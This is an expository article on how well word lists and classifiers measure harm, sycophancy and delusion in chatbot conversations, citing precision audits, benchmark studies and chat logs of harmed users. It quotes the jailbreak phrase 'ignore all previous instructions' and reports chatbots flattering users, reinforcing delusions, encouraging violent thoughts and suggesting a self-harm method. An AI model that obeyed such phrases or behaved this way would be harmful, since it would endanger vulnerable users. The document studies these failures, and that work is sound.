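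Part of the original finding still held. In the remaining messages, the average number of anger words per message rose from 0.019 before the first attack to 0.039 after it, but Pury found no reliable further increase during the day. In *Automatic or the people?*, Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) accepted the correction. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes them as admitting that the automated messages "did distort our findings for anger", although they maintained that the results for sadness and anxiety were unaffected.

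Chatbot transcripts also contain standard text. If a developer added a fixed message about crisis helplines to its chatbot's replies in June, a count of distress words over whole transcripts would rise that month even if users felt no different than in May. Reading a few dozen matches in context, as Pury recommends, would probably reveal the problem.

### Measured precision in chatbot conversations

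Zeng and colleagues measured how often their markers were right. They applied their lexicon to 1,498,473 user messages in 777,453 English conversations. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors test and compare language models.

The lexicon has eight categories, each with 7 to 16 text patterns. The researchers took several precautions against false matches. For example, they tied many of the insult patterns to the word "you". They also ignored matches in the middle of messages longer than 800 characters, where users often paste in other people's writing, but still counted jailbreak matches there.

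To measure precision, they sampled up to 80 matches from each category, except deceptive manipulation (such as falsely claiming to be a doctor), which was rare enough that they used every match. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each match, with instructions to accept it only if the user, writing in their own voice and addressing the assistant, did what the category described. Hostility towards someone else counted as a false match, as did quotations, fiction, role-play scripts, code and translation tasks.

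| Category | Correct matches / matches labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 61 / 74 | 82.4% |
| Sexual coercion | 57 / 78 | 73.1% |
| Threat | 36 / 73 | 49.3% |
| Deceptive manipulation | 9 / 23 | 39.1% |
| Insult | 21 / 70 | 30.0% |
| Demanding speech | 13 / 79 | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 9 / 78 | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | 1 / 76 | 1.3% |

The differences between categories make sense because people who type "ignore all previous instructions" are usually trying to get a chatbot to do so, whereas people swear for many reasons, including delight. The demanding-speech category includes the phrase "yes or no", which also appears in routine requests to classify a text. Average precision across the categories, weighted by how often each one matched, was 39.5 per cent.

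These errors change which behaviour looks most common. In the raw counts, profanity terms matched 0.79 per cent of user messages and jailbreak terms matched 0.43 per cent. Multiplying each figure by its precision reduces profanity to about 0.09 per cent and jailbreaks to 0.35 per cent. Even the jailbreak figure partly reflects many users pasting in the same ready-made prompts, since the 6,403 flagged messages contained only 2,199 distinct texts.

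False matches can also make a real relationship look weaker, as Loughran and McDonald found with noisy financial words. Zeng and colleagues examined whether users became hostile after the assistant apologised. With all eight categories, the odds of a hostile next message were 1.56 times as high after an apology as after other replies, after adjusting for factors such as reply length. When they dropped the three least precise categories, the ratio rose to 1.69. The margins of error overlap, so the rise is only weak evidence that false matches had diluted the relationship.

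The researchers also tested three markers in the assistant's replies, using 60 matches for each. Precision was 88.3 per cent for apologies, 76.7 per cent for refusals and 18.3 per cent for hedges (expressions of uncertainty). The hedge patterns include "maybe" and "I think", and most of their matches came from fiction, where a character is the one expressing uncertainty. Counting these words would therefore mostly measure how many stories people had asked the chatbot to write, rather than how cautious it is.

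### Agreement with a second detector

Each message in the collection came with labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, a trained model that detects toxic content. Zeng and colleagues compared their lexicon with the classifier's labels for harassment and hate. The lexicon flagged 31,755 user messages and the classifier flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were in both groups.

By simple counting, the two detectors agree on 97.2 per cent of messages. That sounds impressive, but nearly all of the agreement consists of messages that neither flags. Two detectors that flagged the same numbers of messages at random would still agree on about 96.8 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the detectors achieve:

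kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.9721 − 0.9683) ÷ (1 − 0.9683) ≈ 0.12

A kappa of 0 means the detectors agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they agree perfectly. At 0.12, either detector would be a poor substitute for the other.

Both can be working correctly despite the low figure, because they detect different things. A message telling a chatbot to ignore its rules puts pressure on it but contains nothing toxic, while a user who asks for a racist joke wants toxic content without being hostile to the chatbot. The judge examined 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged and found that 8.1 per cent of them were aimed at the chatbot.

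The detectors could also be wrong when they agreed. Of the sampled messages that both flagged, 35.0 per cent were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others were erotica or role-play with a lot of swearing, which can trigger both a swear-word list and a toxicity classifier.

Zeng and colleagues used these precision figures to correct their estimate of how often users mistreat the assistant. Together, the lexicon and the harassment labels flagged 3.00 per cent of user messages. The correction works roughly as follows:

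| Detector that flags the message | Messages | Precision | Estimated correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

The detectors flagged 3.00 per cent of all user messages, but only an estimated 13,470 messages, or 0.90 per cent, were flagged correctly, so about seven in ten flags were wrong. Reporting the raw 3.00 per cent as the rate of mistreatment would have overstated the share of correctly flagged messages more than threefold.

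The audit's broad ordering of the categories is more trustworthy than its exact percentages. One model judge labelled each item once, without seeing the rest of the conversation. Because the researchers had cut the sampled messages to 600 characters, the words that triggered the match were missing from 13.2 per cent of the labelled items, which probably made precision look slightly worse than it was. One author relabelled 107 items without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it between 83 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task. But profanity was the only lexicon category in that check, so nobody checked the judge's labels for jailbreaks and sexual coercion, the two largest categories after correction.

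Visitors to a site for testing models are likely to probe and provoke the models more than ordinary users do, and Zeng and colleagues warn against applying the rates they found there to other settings.

The correction also deals only with false matches. To look for missed cases, the author read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four of them. A sample this small, all from one part of the collection, can't give a reliable rate. The result is still worrying because there are so many unflagged messages. If 1 per cent of them contained mistreatment, the missed cases would outnumber all the estimated correct flags.

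### Harm that uses none of the listed words

Missed cases are harder to study than false matches. An analyst can find false matches by reading the messages the score flagged, but finding missed cases requires reading the unflagged messages, which are usually most of the data. If one unflagged message in 1,000 contained the target, a random sample of 300 unflagged messages would have about a 74 per cent chance of containing no missed cases.

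Word lists often miss harm that is implied. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user, "Your sister hasn't called for weeks, has she? I'm always here." The reply implies that the chatbot is more reliable than the sister, but no single word in it signals danger. The analyst could add "I'm always here" to the list, but the list would then also match harmless uses of the phrase, which a chatbot might say at the end of a conversation about a crossword.

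A list of rude words misses harmful requests that are phrased politely. A user might write, "Could you kindly help me word a letter so that my ex-wife is too nervous to go home?" The request contains no insult, but its purpose is to intimidate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that lexicons like theirs miss toxic content when the user phrases it politely or directs it at a third party.

A chatbot can also agree with a user without praising them. If a user says they feel fine and will stop taking their prescribed tablets, the chatbot might answer, "That makes sense. Shall we plan your first week?" A count of phrases such as "brilliant insight" would score this reply zero for flattery, even though the reply supports a decision that could put the user in hospital.

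Humour caused trouble in the real case of Comment Robert, a chatbot that comments uninvited on users' posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. People who have received odd or hurtful replies from Robert share them in an online group called the Robert Victims Alliance. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 4,100 of these exchanges, kept 3,946 after cleaning the data, and scored Robert's replies with Perspective API. The average scores for toxicity and insult were low.

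The researchers then read a sample of exchanges in which users had reacted with anger or distress, especially those with low toxicity scores. In one, a user complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades or tattoo needles, and an early version of Robert cheerfully suggested another household object they could injure themselves with. In others, Robert repeatedly posted exaggerated praise that users took as mockery. Chen and colleagues call this "covert toxicity".

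The study shows that such replies can get past Perspective, but it can't show how often. People chose which exchanges to submit, probably favouring the funny and the shocking, and the researchers deliberately looked for upset users in their second reading. A low average is also compatible with a few very harmful replies. Reporting the scores of the replies that users found hurtful would have been more informative.

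Language may explain some of the failure. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. The Weibo replies were in Chinese, so Perspective may have missed some hostility that it would have caught in English. Translation seems unlikely to solve the problem of a joke about self-harm, though, because the danger comes from what the user has just said, and Perspective scores each text without its context.

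### Perspective's errors on particular kinds of text

Perspective is a trained classifier, so its errors show that replacing a word list with a statistical model does not automatically solve these problems. Hartmann and colleagues' review describes errors in both directions:

- **Identity terms:** in Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores because they named an identity.
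- **Reclaimed slurs:** Perspective flags slurs too often when members of the targeted group use them about themselves or among friends.
- **Counterspeech:** it can label a reply hateful when the writer is objecting to hate, perhaps by repeating the offensive words.
- **Implicit hate:** it systematically misses hostility that readers can recognise only with background knowledge.

Hartmann and colleagues think the pattern points to a reliance on surface features, such as identity terms and signs of dialect, combined with a lack of context. Perspective also flags African-American English disproportionately. The researchers can't trace these biases to a cause because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or how.

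Both kinds of error affect the people whom abusers target most. Their own harmless posts are more likely to be flagged, while the less obvious abuse against them goes undetected. An overall accuracy figure would hide this, so anyone testing a risk score needs to report its errors separately for different groups and kinds of text.

Length limits can also hide harm in long replies. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation does not mention. A chatbot's answer could easily be several times that length, and nothing past the limit would affect the score.

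### When "I stand corrected" is sycophantic

Correction phrases are especially hard to interpret because a genuine match can still support the wrong conclusion. A chatbot may write "I stand corrected" after a valid objection or a mistaken one, and the phrase is sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

A lexicon that always treats "I stand corrected" as a sign of deference therefore penalises a chatbot for admitting real mistakes. A chatbot that defended all its errors would get a better score. How often the marker is right (its precision) depends on how often the users who object are mistaken, which a match on the chatbot's words doesn't show. If 80 of 100 objections are valid and the chatbot gives in to all of them, it has been sycophantic 20 times, so the marker's precision is 0.2. If only 20 are valid, the precision is 0.8, although the chatbot has behaved in the same way.

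More accurate pattern matching would not show whether an apology is sycophantic. In Zeng and colleagues' study, 88.3 per cent of matches for the apology marker, which includes "I was wrong", were genuine apologies. Of these, 56.6 per cent came with a refusal or no real answer, and the rest came with a substantive answer. Apologies in either group may or may not be sycophantic, because the labels do not record whether the assistant had anything to apologise for.

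To judge a chatbot's change of mind, someone has to check the disputed claim. This is easy in arithmetic, and researchers can build tests around questions with known answers. It is much harder when a user objects to advice about a marriage or a career, where there may be no agreed answer.

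## Does the score follow real harm?

A marker can match the right behaviour every time and still be useless for predicting harm. Reading the matches in context, as Zeng and colleagues did, tests only whether the words mean what the analyst thinks they mean. To test a score as a measure of risk or harm, researchers need other measurements of the same people or conversations. They look for three kinds of evidence:

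- **Convergent:** the score agrees with other measures of the same construct.
- **Discriminant:** it has a weaker relation, or none, to measures of different constructs.
- **Criterion:** it is related to an outcome that someone recorded independently, such as a hospital admission.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table for examining convergent and discriminant evidence together. It needs at least two constructs, each measured by at least two methods. In this invented example, researchers use a word list and a questionnaire to measure both emotional dependence on a companion app and enjoyment of role-play. Six months later, clinicians who have not seen the results rate how far each user's mental health has declined. Their ratings add criterion evidence in the bottom row.

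| | Dependence, word list | Dependence, questionnaire | Role-play, word list | Role-play, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, questionnaire | 0.25 | | | |
| Role-play, word list | 0.65 | 0.10 | | |
| Role-play, questionnaire | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 | |
| Clinicians' rating of decline | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The word list for dependence correlates more strongly with the role-play questionnaire (0.40) than with the dependence questionnaire (0.25), so it seems to measure role-play better than dependence. Its highest correlation, 0.65, is with the other word list, perhaps because both contain affectionate words. It is almost unrelated to later decline. With enough users, a developer could still truthfully report a "statistically significant" correlation of 0.25 with an established questionnaire, and readers who saw only that figure might think the score worked.

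### Emotion words and reported emotion

Researchers have mostly used social media to test whether word counts match people's feelings. Warren (2019), in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, describes the usual reasoning that, since tweets contain more positive words in the morning, most people must be in a better mood then.

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues challenged the assumption that counting emotion words shows how people feel in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, which compared word counts on Facebook posts with human raters' judgements of the emotion in them. Other researchers found that, with rare exceptions, dictionary scores for tweets and Facebook updates had low correlations with answers to a standard mood questionnaire, even among people who said they often expressed their emotions online. LIWC's emotion scores for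 everyday speech had no significant association with what speakers reported feeling at the time.

Positive words can even be more common where people are less satisfied with their lives. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup well-being survey across 1,208 US counties. Counties whose tweets had more of LIWC's positive emotion words reported lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. For LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that people had rated from sad to happy, the correlation was −0.27. LIWC's negative emotion words were also more common in counties with lower life satisfaction, as expected.

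A few common words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of matches for positive emotion, and all three were more frequent in unhappier and poorer counties. People may write "lol" to show flirtation, irony or sympathy as well as amusement. Deleting the three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Jaidka and colleagues chose which words to delete after looking at the errors, so the shortened list still needs testing on new data.

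Some negative words, such as "frustrating", "embarrassing" and "weird", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people used them more. Much of what the dictionaries detected was a difference in how people in richer and poorer regions write, and most of the associations shrank when the researchers controlled for income and education.

Averaging word counts over a large group cancels random errors, so a count too noisy for one person may still work for the group, but averaging doesn't remove habits of speech that the group shares. This is why LIWC's positive emotion score had a slight positive correlation with well-being (0.04) among 2,321 individual Facebook users but a negative one across whole counties. The users of two chatbots could differ in the same way if one group was younger and wrote "lol" more often.

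Group-level estimates can still work, though. Models trained on whole sentences or survey answers gave county estimates that correlated with survey measures in the expected direction. The best correlations were between 0.51 and 0.64, helped by training on the same kind of county data.

The case for measuring lasting traits is stronger. *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being* (Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker, 2020) analysed essays by 1,567 students and blogs by more than 35,000 people. Writers who used a wider range of negative emotion words tended to have more psychological distress and poorer physical health. The study measured the variety of these words, so it doesn't directly support a score based on their density. *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015) found that among 201 Italian Facebook users, those with more depression and anxiety expressed negative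 emotions more often in their posts.

Word counts can also follow passing moods when people describe an inner experience. *The words of our inner worlds* found that, in reports of dreams and wandering thoughts, LIWC's emotion scores matched the writers' own ratings of their mood. These writers were asked to describe their own experience, whereas a Facebook post has an audience and may be about anything. On this evidence, a word list might work reasonably well on a mood diary that someone keeps with a chatbot, but badly on the same person's requests for help with a spreadsheet.

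A count that is related to an outcome may still add nothing to other information. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* examines this for depression, using five collections of English and Chinese speech with 52 to 275 participants each. The researchers trained classifiers on neural networks' representations of the recordings and, in some cases, the transcripts, then added LIWC word rates. F1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups, rose by 0.002 with one set of features and fell by 0.008 with another.

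The researchers also shuffled the LIWC profiles among participants. The correct profiles scored 0.008 higher than the shuffled ones with the first set of features and 0.001 lower with the second. When the researchers instead shuffled a neural network's representations of the transcripts, the difference was 0.082, which suggests that the test could have detected a strong LIWC signal if there had been one.

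The study could easily have missed a weak benefit from adding word rates to the classifiers. With only five collections, the main statistical test could not have given a p-value below 0.0625, however consistent the benefit. The word rates may also be related to depression without giving the classifiers new information. In the two English collections, depressed participants tended to use more words for negative feelings, the body and death.

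### DelusionScore and talk about delusions

Scores designed for chatbot conversations face the same tests. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, created DelusionScore to measure delusion-related language over the course of a conversation. It is a trained classifier, not a word list, and they built it as follows:

1. They collected 1,500 posts from Reddit communities where people describe psychosis-like experiences, such as r/Paranoia and r/HearingVoicesNetwork, and 1,500 from communities such as r/AskPhysics and r/Cooking.
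2. A language model converted each post into an *embedding*, here a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning.
3. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, learned to distinguish the two groups from three quarters of the posts.
4. For any new text, the probability that it belongs with the psychosis-related posts is its DelusionScore.

On the remaining quarter of the posts, the classifier's average accuracy across the two groups was 0.93. But the test checked whether the classifier identified the type of community a post came from, not whether the post contained a delusion. Two people who read 100 of the posts agreed with the community labels 80 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. The classifier therefore matched the labels more closely than human readers did. It may have done so by recognising the vocabulary of a support group, which has little to do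 with whether the writer is deluded. Two of the researchers also rated conversation turns on a five-point scale, and DelusionScore fell in the matching band 76 per cent of the time.

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence, and people can discuss one without having it. Consider two invented posts:

- "I used to be sure my neighbours were recording me. The medication helped, and now I can see that nobody was."
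- "They moved the transmitter again last night, so I've rewired the hall and lined the loft with foil."

The first writer has recovered and the second seems to be in trouble, but the second post could look more like a post about home improvement. Comparing current delusions with accounts of past ones would show whether DelusionScore can distinguish delusion from its subject matter. The training communities make that distinction harder because they include one for people who feel detached from themselves and another for compulsive daydreamers, and neither experience is a delusion.

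Results by topic also cast doubt on whether the score follows real harm. Shimgekar and colleagues sorted the conversations into themes and measured how fast the score rose in each. In conversations with GPT-5, it rose by 0.0106 per turn for a theme with the keywords "earth", "warming" and "science", and by 0.0095 for a theme about being watched and targeted. A measure of delusion should separate these themes more clearly, even if some of the climate conversations involved conspiracy theories. The researchers acknowledge that the score may partly reflect topics popular in the source communities.

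The users in these conversations were simulated. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, received five posts by a real Reddit user and imitated that person in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, Llama or Qwen. The score rose by about 0.02 per turn when the imitated person came from the psychosis-related communities and fell by about 0.013 per turn when the person came from the other communities.

Shimgekar and colleagues describe the difference as an average increase of 233 per cent over the comparison group. The average scores were about 0.74 and 0.37, which is an increase of about 100 per cent. Neither percentage measures how much more deluded anyone became, because the score is the probability of belonging to a class of Reddit posts.

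The upward trend was consistent across all three chatbots and in conversations of 20, 34 and 50 turns, so it is worth looking for in real conversations. But no real person took part, so the simulations could not strengthen anyone's beliefs or harm anyone. GPT-5-nano might also have exaggerated the person it was imitating, or the two models might have reinforced each other's responses. The researchers recognise these possibilities, call the simulations stress tests and make no clinical claims.

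### A sycophancy scale and 56 benchmarks

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides much fuller evidence about what its measure captures. The measure is a short questionnaire that a person or a model judge completes after reading a conversation. The researchers began with 30 statements and, after studies with 877 people in total, kept eight that fall into three facets: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A").

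To check whether the scale responds to sycophancy, the researchers used conversations with chatbots instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. On a scale from 1 to 5, one sample of raters gave the flattering chatbots an average of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. A new sample, reading different conversations, gave averages of 3.94 and 2.92. Three model judges also distinguished the two kinds of chatbot.

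Raters also reported how empathetic and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. In the final sample of 295 people, the correlations were:

| | Perceived empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.45 | 0.25 |

People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, so the total score was only weakly related to trust. Excitement also correlated more strongly with empathy than with uncritical agreement (0.37) or obsequiousness (0.32), which suggests that it measures warmth at least as much as sycophancy. Someone building a lexicon of flattering phrases could use the scale to find out which facet, if any, the phrases reflect. The scale has not yet been validated against outcomes for users, because the raters read other people's conversations and nobody measured the effect on the users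 themselves.

Such checks matter because AI tests often fail to measure what their names suggest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often disagreed. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many of the correlations between rankings were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that the benchmarks may disagree because one name covers several distinct things, rather than because the tests are badly made.

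Tests of ability had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, which gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate. Model size may explain part of the overlap. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the main factor behind a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a stand-in for model size.

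One well-known bias test, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning. It asks questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two gym-goers, a man and a woman, is strong. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both mistakes lower its accuracy. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

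Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A developer therefore needs to compare a new word list with a different kind of measure.

### Markers in the conversations of harmed users

Chat logs from people who came to harm are rare. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained them from 19 users, some through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One user died by suicide, and others damaged their careers and relationships during weeks of delusion.

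The researchers used a model judge to label each message with any of 28 codes that applied, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. On a sample of 560 messages, the judge agreed with the majority of human readers at a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the readers themselves. It labelled more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic and 37.5 per cent as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

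These figures come from the logs of 19 harmed users, so they don't show how common sycophancy is among people who come to no harm, and without that rate we can't tell how well it works as a warning sign. Suppose a monitoring system flags anyone who receives sycophantic replies more than half the time, and it catches 18 of the 19 harmed users. The flag is nearly worthless if 90 per cent of unharmed users also exceed that threshold, but it could be very useful if only 1 per cent do.

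The rate could well be high among unharmed users too. GPT-4o produced 81 per cent of the conversations in the study, and it may have flattered everyone. The sycophancy category also includes restating what the user said to signal understanding, which good tutors and counsellors do as well. The judge found this in 36.3 per cent of the chatbots' messages. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the amount of delusional content in the rest partly reflects how they chose them. They state that their codes describe these users and cannot classify conversations as delusional.

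Conversations lasted more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. This comparison also includes only the harmed group, and a long conversation is not in itself harmful. Users who were already attached to the chatbot might have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking.

Rare behaviours may be more informative than common ones. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged them in a third of these cases. Such a reply is dangerous regardless of what happens in other people's conversations, but it would barely affect a score based on the density of flattering phrases.

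Researchers could find out which codes distinguish harmed users by adding a comparison group of unharmed people who used the same model just as heavily in the same months. The judges would not know which group each log came from.

### Studies that measure users' outcomes

Sehgal and colleagues compared 195 participants who had at least moderate depressive symptoms with 571 who did not. The groups' wording differed only slightly, by 0.29 standard deviations for first-person pronouns and 0.22 for absolutist words. Time of day was slightly more informative than either. Participants with more symptoms held 14.2 per cent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7 per cent for the others, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

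The best language classifier in the study was only a little better than chance. Given one random person with symptoms and one without, it would score the person with symptoms higher about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Its precision of 0.341 also looks modest next to the 0.255 expected from flagging people at random.

ChatGPT's replies were about equally sycophantic to people with more symptoms and to the rest. A model judge rated the replies on the same three facets that Rehani and colleagues use, and the average totals were 3.86 and 3.83, respectively. Uncritical agreement was slightly higher for people with more symptoms, but this difference did not hold up after the researchers adjusted for topic, model and other factors. A sycophancy score would therefore have been a poor guide to who was depressed. The study can't show whether sycophancy makes depression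 worse, because the researchers measured symptoms once and asked only about the previous two weeks.

An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot, and participants made their final choice.

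The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of users with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82.3 per cent of the 249 experts surveyed had expected AI advice to push such users further apart. The chatbot also improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought users together less, but they did not end up measurably further apart than people who had no chatbot.

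If the feared harm is that people become more extreme, a sycophancy score would have ranked the two chatbots correctly, since the more sycophantic one had the worse effect. But the ordinary chatbot's score would not have measured the amount of harm, because people who used it moved away from their initial leanings. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts, which a list of flattering phrases would not count. The conversations were brief and concerned economic choices, so the results may not apply to someone who spends weeks discussing a delusion with a chatbot.

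Medical records could provide stronger evidence about serious harm. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a planned study at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma hopes to find markers that predict an acute crisis.

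Sarma calls the link between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of psychosis, a cause of it, or something that worsens an illness already developing. One UCSF patient came to believe she could reach a digital version of her dead brother, and a chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." She had no history of psychosis, but she had gone days with little sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, both risk factors.

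Dated records would help show whether a marker rose before or after symptoms began. A rise in a patient's logs weeks before the first symptoms might give useful warning, even if the marker was not a cause. A rise only afterwards would more likely be a sign of the illness. Researchers could also compare each patient's logs before a crisis with their logs from a stable period, which would largely cancel out lasting habits of speech, such as frequent use of "lol".

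## Weights and addition: what the total means

Even if every marker in a score had a proven link to harm, someone would still have to decide how much each one counts. Adding the markers together assumes that they share a unit and that a given amount of one always counts as much as some fixed amount of another. It also assumes that a high value on one marker can make up for a low value on another.

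In Vidler and Middleweek's relational harm score, H(r), the caps and the factor of 50 put word densities on the same 0-to-1 scale as VADER's negative share of the text, but the two measures are different kinds of quantity. The weights determine how much of one adds as much to the score as a given amount of the other. In a 200-word post with one intimacy term and one bug term, a second intimacy term adds 0.1 to the score. For negativity to add as much, VADER's negative share would have to rise by 0.33, or a third of the text. A fifth intimacy term adds nothing, because the density reaches its cap at four.

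The OECD's handbook notes that weights in a sum set how much of one part makes up for a loss in another, although the people who choose them usually mean them to express importance. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) uses the term "mashup" for an index whose producer can choose the parts and weights freely, limited only by the available data. One example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Ravallion calculated that its 2010 version implicitly valued an extra year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. Members of the team behind the index replied that it was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs do not express values. They may not have intended them to, but the trade-offs still determine which countries rise and fall in the ranking.

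The assumption that parts can offset one another is the most worrying one for a risk score. In this invented example, a score gives equal weight to three kinds of language in a chatbot's replies:

| Part | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Affection | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Discouraging contact with other people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In conversation A, the chatbot gushes over a user's first poem. In conversation B, it advises the user, in a businesslike tone, to stop answering calls from family. A reviewer would want to see B first, but the score does not rank B above A.

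The OECD suggests multiplying the parts (a geometric mean) to limit this kind of offsetting. This method penalises low values, which suits an index of national achievement meant to expose weak spots, but in a risk score the danger lies in the high values. Here it gives 0 for A and about 0.22 for B, which looks better, but B would also have scored 0 if it had contained no flattery, whatever its other values.

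Taking the highest part instead of the average would give 0.6 for A and 1 for B, but the noisiest category, such as Zeng and colleagues' identity-hate terms, could then determine the whole score.

### One underlying state or several separate hazards

The parts of a score should rise and fall together if the measure is *reflective*, meaning that one underlying state causes them all. Low mood, for instance, might lead someone to write "I" more often, use more words like "never" and complain of tiredness. In a *formative* measure, the parts make up the index and need not move together. A home safety index might add up damp, loose wiring and steep stairs. No single property of the house causes all three, and steep stairs are dangerous whether or not the wiring is sound.

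Most measurement theory assumes reflective indicators, which the construct affects. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, defend indicators that directly affect the construct. They call their defence "a minority report" and warn that such indicators have serious implications for standard methods such as factor analysis and reliability theory.

Internal consistency is a good example. Test designers often report it as Cronbach's alpha, which, for k standardised parts with an average correlation of r, is:

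alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three parts with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.75, and three unrelated parts give 0. An alpha of 0 would be a problem for the mood markers, which should rise together because they have a common cause, but not for the home safety index. A high alpha doesn't prove that a measure is reflective, since damp and bad wiring may occur together because both are common in old houses.

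Developers improving a questionnaire usually drop items that correlate poorly with the rest. Doing this to a formative risk index could remove the most dangerous behaviour because it is rare. In the chat logs of harmed users that Moore and colleagues studied, violent thoughts were so rare that a chatbot's encouragement of them would barely correlate with everyday flattery, but an index of danger should still include it.

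It is often unclear which kind a risk score is. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in conversations of up to 12 turns with a simulated user who, in most conditions, grew increasingly attached to the chatbot. Two model judges rated each reply on seven signals, from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). Combining these ratings raises the same questions as combining word counts.

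The researchers grouped six of the signals under anthropomorphism (accepting that the chatbot has human traits), attachment and dependency, which they describe as conceptually distinct. Averaging distinct things is a formative design, but their argument that the overall score is valid is reflective, because it relies on all seven signals loading positively on the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation. Ravallion warns that such component methods make sense only when all the parts are proxies for the same concept.

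The signals may also have risen together because of the experiment's design. The simulated user escalated all three kinds of behaviour at once in one condition and none of them in the control condition, which would make even unrelated signals correlate. The second component separated dependency from anthropomorphism, which is some evidence that the parts are distinct.

H(r) is just as hard to classify. Vidler and Middleweek treat relational language as the main sign of a disrupted bond, as in a reflective measure. But their formula requires both an intimacy term and a bug term, which looks more like defining relational harm by its components.

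If one state causes all the markers, the developer can use the correlations between them to help identify the most informative markers and weight them accordingly. If the markers are separate hazards, those correlations don't measure how dangerous each one is, so the developer has to base the weights on outcome data or on an explicit judgement about what matters most.

### Stated and effective weights

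A part with a weight of one third does not necessarily have a third of the influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a measure from psychometrics called the *effective weight*, which can be written as:

effective weight = covariance of the weighted part with the total ÷ variance of the total

The effective weights of all the parts add up to 1. A part that hardly varies has little effect on who scores high or low, whatever its stated weight, while parts that rise together reinforce one another.

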